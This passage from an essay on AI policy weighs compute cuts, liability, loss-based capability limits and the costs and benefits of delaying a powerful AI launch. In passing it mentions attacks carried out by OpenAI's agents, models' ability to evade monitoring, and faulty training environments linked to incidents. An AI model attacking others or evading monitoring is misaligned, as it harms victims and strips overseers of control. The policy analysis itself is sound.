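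If computing power triples each year, a 90% cut would return it to its level about two years earlier, and a 99% cut to its level about four years earlier. Such a cut would interrupt many existing AI services, which OpenAI's pauses did not. It would also give three organisations the kind of central power that d/acc aims to avoid, though they could use it only to stop everyone at once.

### Resilience and liability

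Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject forecasts of extinction as a basis for policy. They want governments to build what they call resilience, by preparing for many kinds of harm without predicting which will occur. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They recommend accident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences for essential services.

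They also expect many protections to work better outside the AI model. A model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether the customer will use it for advertising or fraud, but an email provider can check the sender and the links. They think restricting advanced models to a few companies would leave everyone else unprepared if the technology leaked.

Resilience requires that society survive the first failure and have time to respond. Amodei warns that AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months, which would leave little time to respond. OpenAI takes an intermediate position. It says that AI at about today's level fits the "normal technology" view and needs minimal additional regulation, but it treats superintelligence as a separate case. The disagreement is therefore partly about where normal technology ends and superintelligence begins.

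Jason Crawford regards safety as something that engineers and institutions produce, like speed or comfort. In his account of American factories, injured workers at first had to sue their employers and usually lost. From about 1911, state laws made employers pay for injuries regardless of who was at fault. This gave employers and their insurers a reason to count accidents and fit guards to machines. The laws didn't require factories to slow down, and they let people who knew the machines decide how to prevent injuries.

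Similar liability for AI could work well for damage like the attacks by OpenAI's agents, because the victims could claim compensation. It would work poorly for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

### Limits on capability

According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed a common measure that companies could use to set limits.

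Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and lower is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects the next important range to be 0.68–0.70, a perplexity of about 2.0.

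Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a broader version of the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that they would apply the limits even to AI that shared human goals, because people might still be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

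The proposal omits many details that a working rule would need. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

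Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. He gave three reasons:

- **It misses much of what makes models capable.** Companies measure loss after pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but Anthropic's capability index gives them 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model first.
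- **Companies could evade it cheaply.** According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable.
- **It could encourage more dangerous training.** If only pretraining had a limit, companies would do more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

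Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. The companies' figures are also hard to compare, because each company measures loss on its own data. If one company tested its models on harder code than another, its models would look weaker, so it could go further before reaching the limit.

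These are strong objections to a rule that uses loss alone. But Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements, and Kaplan wants to keep loss as one measure among several. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A company that had to stop when any of these crossed a limit could not avoid stopping by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Someone outside the company would still have to check the results, and Kaplan raises the possibility of independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies.

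Loss does have an advantage over the computing limits in the 2025 treaty drafts and California's law. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who prefers loss to computing power because much recent progress has come from more efficient training. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A rule with California's threshold would have missed them.

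### Can people separate protection from danger?

Differential development and d/acc assume that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones and advance them separately. Building resilience requires defences that do not also strengthen attackers, and limiting capabilities requires a way to continue safety research without advancing dangerous abilities. How well this separation works varies by field.

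Physical defences against disease are the easiest protective technologies to separate from dangerous ones. A better air filter protects a school from both influenza and an engineered virus, and nobody can use it to start an epidemic. The same is broadly true of protective clothing and stocks of medicine.

Drug research is harder to divide into safe and dangerous work, because knowledge that helps chemists avoid poisons can also help software find them. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, described reversing software that normally steered drug design away from poisonous molecules. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. Making them would still require materials and skill.

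Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity both begin by finding flaws, so the outcome depends on who finds them first and how fast defenders repair them. OpenAI describes Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use the most advanced AI before similar models become widely available. Suppose defenders have a six-month lead. If they repair half of the remaining serious flaws every two months, only an eighth will be left when attackers catch up. If repairing half takes six months, half will be left. In this example, the speed of repair determines whether the same AI model is mainly protective or much more dangerous.

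AI safety research can make AI more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The method made models better at following instructions and helped turn them into successful products, which brought in money to build more powerful ones.

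Safety research that also speeds up AI progress can still be worthwhile. Suppose the risk from AI is falling by 10% of its current level each year, and a new safety method would immediately remove another 2%. If the method also makes AI more useful and brings superintelligence forward by one month, it still reduces the risk overall, because the lost month of safety work would have reduced the risk by only about 0.9%. If it brings superintelligence forward by more than about 2.3 months, it increases the risk.

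Some useful technologies are easier to separate from dangerous ones than others, and a funder can start with the clearest cases. A funder can support better air filters without judging when superintelligence will arrive. But better filters would do little to control a superintelligent AI, and where the same system has both useful and dangerous abilities, governments may still have to decide whether to delay it.

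### A six-month delay, worked through

Suppose a company has nearly finished a powerful AI system, and a government could delay its launch by six months. If the system would have prevented every death from the day of its launch, the delay would lead to about 31 million deaths, at Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. In a population of 8.2 billion, the expected number of lives saved would equal that loss if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points.

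Bostrom estimated in 2003 that, for someone who counts all possible future lives, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. At that rate, a reduction of 0.00000005 percentage points is enough to justify a six-month delay.

Bostrom's timing formula finds the best length of a delay. When the length is already fixed, as it is here, a simpler calculation gives the benefit:

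reduction in risk = initial risk × [1 − (1 − g)ᵗ]

If the initial risk is 5% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a six-month delay lowers the risk by 0.26 percentage points, which saves an expected 21 million of the people now alive. This is fewer than the 31 million lost to the delay, so someone who counts only people now alive should reject it.

The table changes one part of this example at a time. Deaths are in millions.

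| Change to the example | Deaths caused by delay | Expected deaths avoided | Verdict if only present people count | Verdict if all future people count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 21 | Launch | Delay |
| AI could prevent half of all deaths | 16 | 21 | Delay | Delay |
| AI could prevent five million deaths a year, and the delay postpones 30% of that benefit | 0.75 | 21 | Delay | Delay |
| The initial risk is 1% | 31 | 4 | Launch | Delay |
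| The initial risk is 20% | 31 | 84 | Delay | Delay |
| Safety work removes 20% of the risk a year | 31 | 43 | Delay | Delay |
| Nobody uses the time for safety work | 31 | 0 | Launch | Launch |
| A rival launches an equally risky system after three months | 16 | 11 | Launch | Delay |
| A rival launches on the original date with a risk of 6% | 0 | −82 | Launch | Launch |

The share of deaths that AI could prevent matters most for people who count only the present generation. If AI would prevent every death, the initial risk must be above 7.4% to justify the delay. If it would prevent half of them, the threshold is 3.7%. With the smaller benefit in the third row of the table, the threshold is 0.18%, below the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. A person who considers extinction unlikely could therefore support the delay if safety work succeeded and rivals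 also waited.

Discounting makes later deaths count for less, although a long testing period does not by itself reduce the number of deaths. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 31 million deaths count as 23 million if the benefits begin ten years after the launch, and as 17 million if they begin after twenty. In the original example, the twenty-year wait would reverse the conclusion.

Counting years of life instead of lives can also change whether a delay is justified. If each patient who died during the delay would otherwise have gained ten years, while extinction would take an average of 40 years from each person, the delay needs to reduce extinction risk by only about 0.1 percentage points, rather than 0.4. The figure stays at 0.4 if AI would give everyone the same very long life.

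If one developer delays and a rival launches an equally safe system on the original date, patients lose nothing, but nobody is safer either. If the rival is less careful, the delay does harm. In the last row of the table, one extra percentage point of risk adds an expected 82 million deaths, far more than the largest possible loss from postponing cures.

Other dangers also continue during a delay. The growth-and-risk models suggest that waiting might add about 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of extinction if a safe AI would otherwise remove those dangers. A six-month delay would add 0.05 points, which would almost exactly cancel the delay's benefit if the initial AI risk is 1%. Longtermists could then reasonably disagree about the delay, even though its effect on medicine would hardly matter to them.

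Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic recently chose a shorter delay, postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. If this eventually held back a system able to prevent every death by six weeks, about seven million people would die who could have been saved, and the delay would have to reduce risk by 0.09 percentage points to break even. When a company announces what it will do with the time, it is also easier to check afterwards whether the delay achieved anything.

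A reader can judge a similar proposal by asking these questions in order, and may have an answer before needing to estimate the value of future lives.

1. **Will someone use the time to reduce the danger?** If not, the delay gives up benefits and achieves nothing.
2. **What will rivals do?** If a less careful developer would launch first, the delay may increase the risk.
3. **Could protective technology achieve the same reduction without a delay?** If so, it is the better choice. If it could achieve only part of the reduction, the delay has to be worthwhile for the rest.
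4. **How large is the risk now, and how much would the delay reduce it?** A range of estimates is enough if the whole range supports the same decision.
5. **How many deaths would the new system prevent that existing AI and medicine would not?** The answer should leave out benefits that the delay doesn't postpone.
6. **Whose lives count?** This can decide the matter when the delay would make people safer but cost more present lives than it is expected to save.
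7. **What would end the delay?** If AI could prevent half of all deaths and a six-month delay lasted two years, it would cost 62 million lives instead of 16 million. If safety work had achieved nothing after the first six months, the expected saving would still be only 21 million, and a delay that began as a good decision would have become a bad one.
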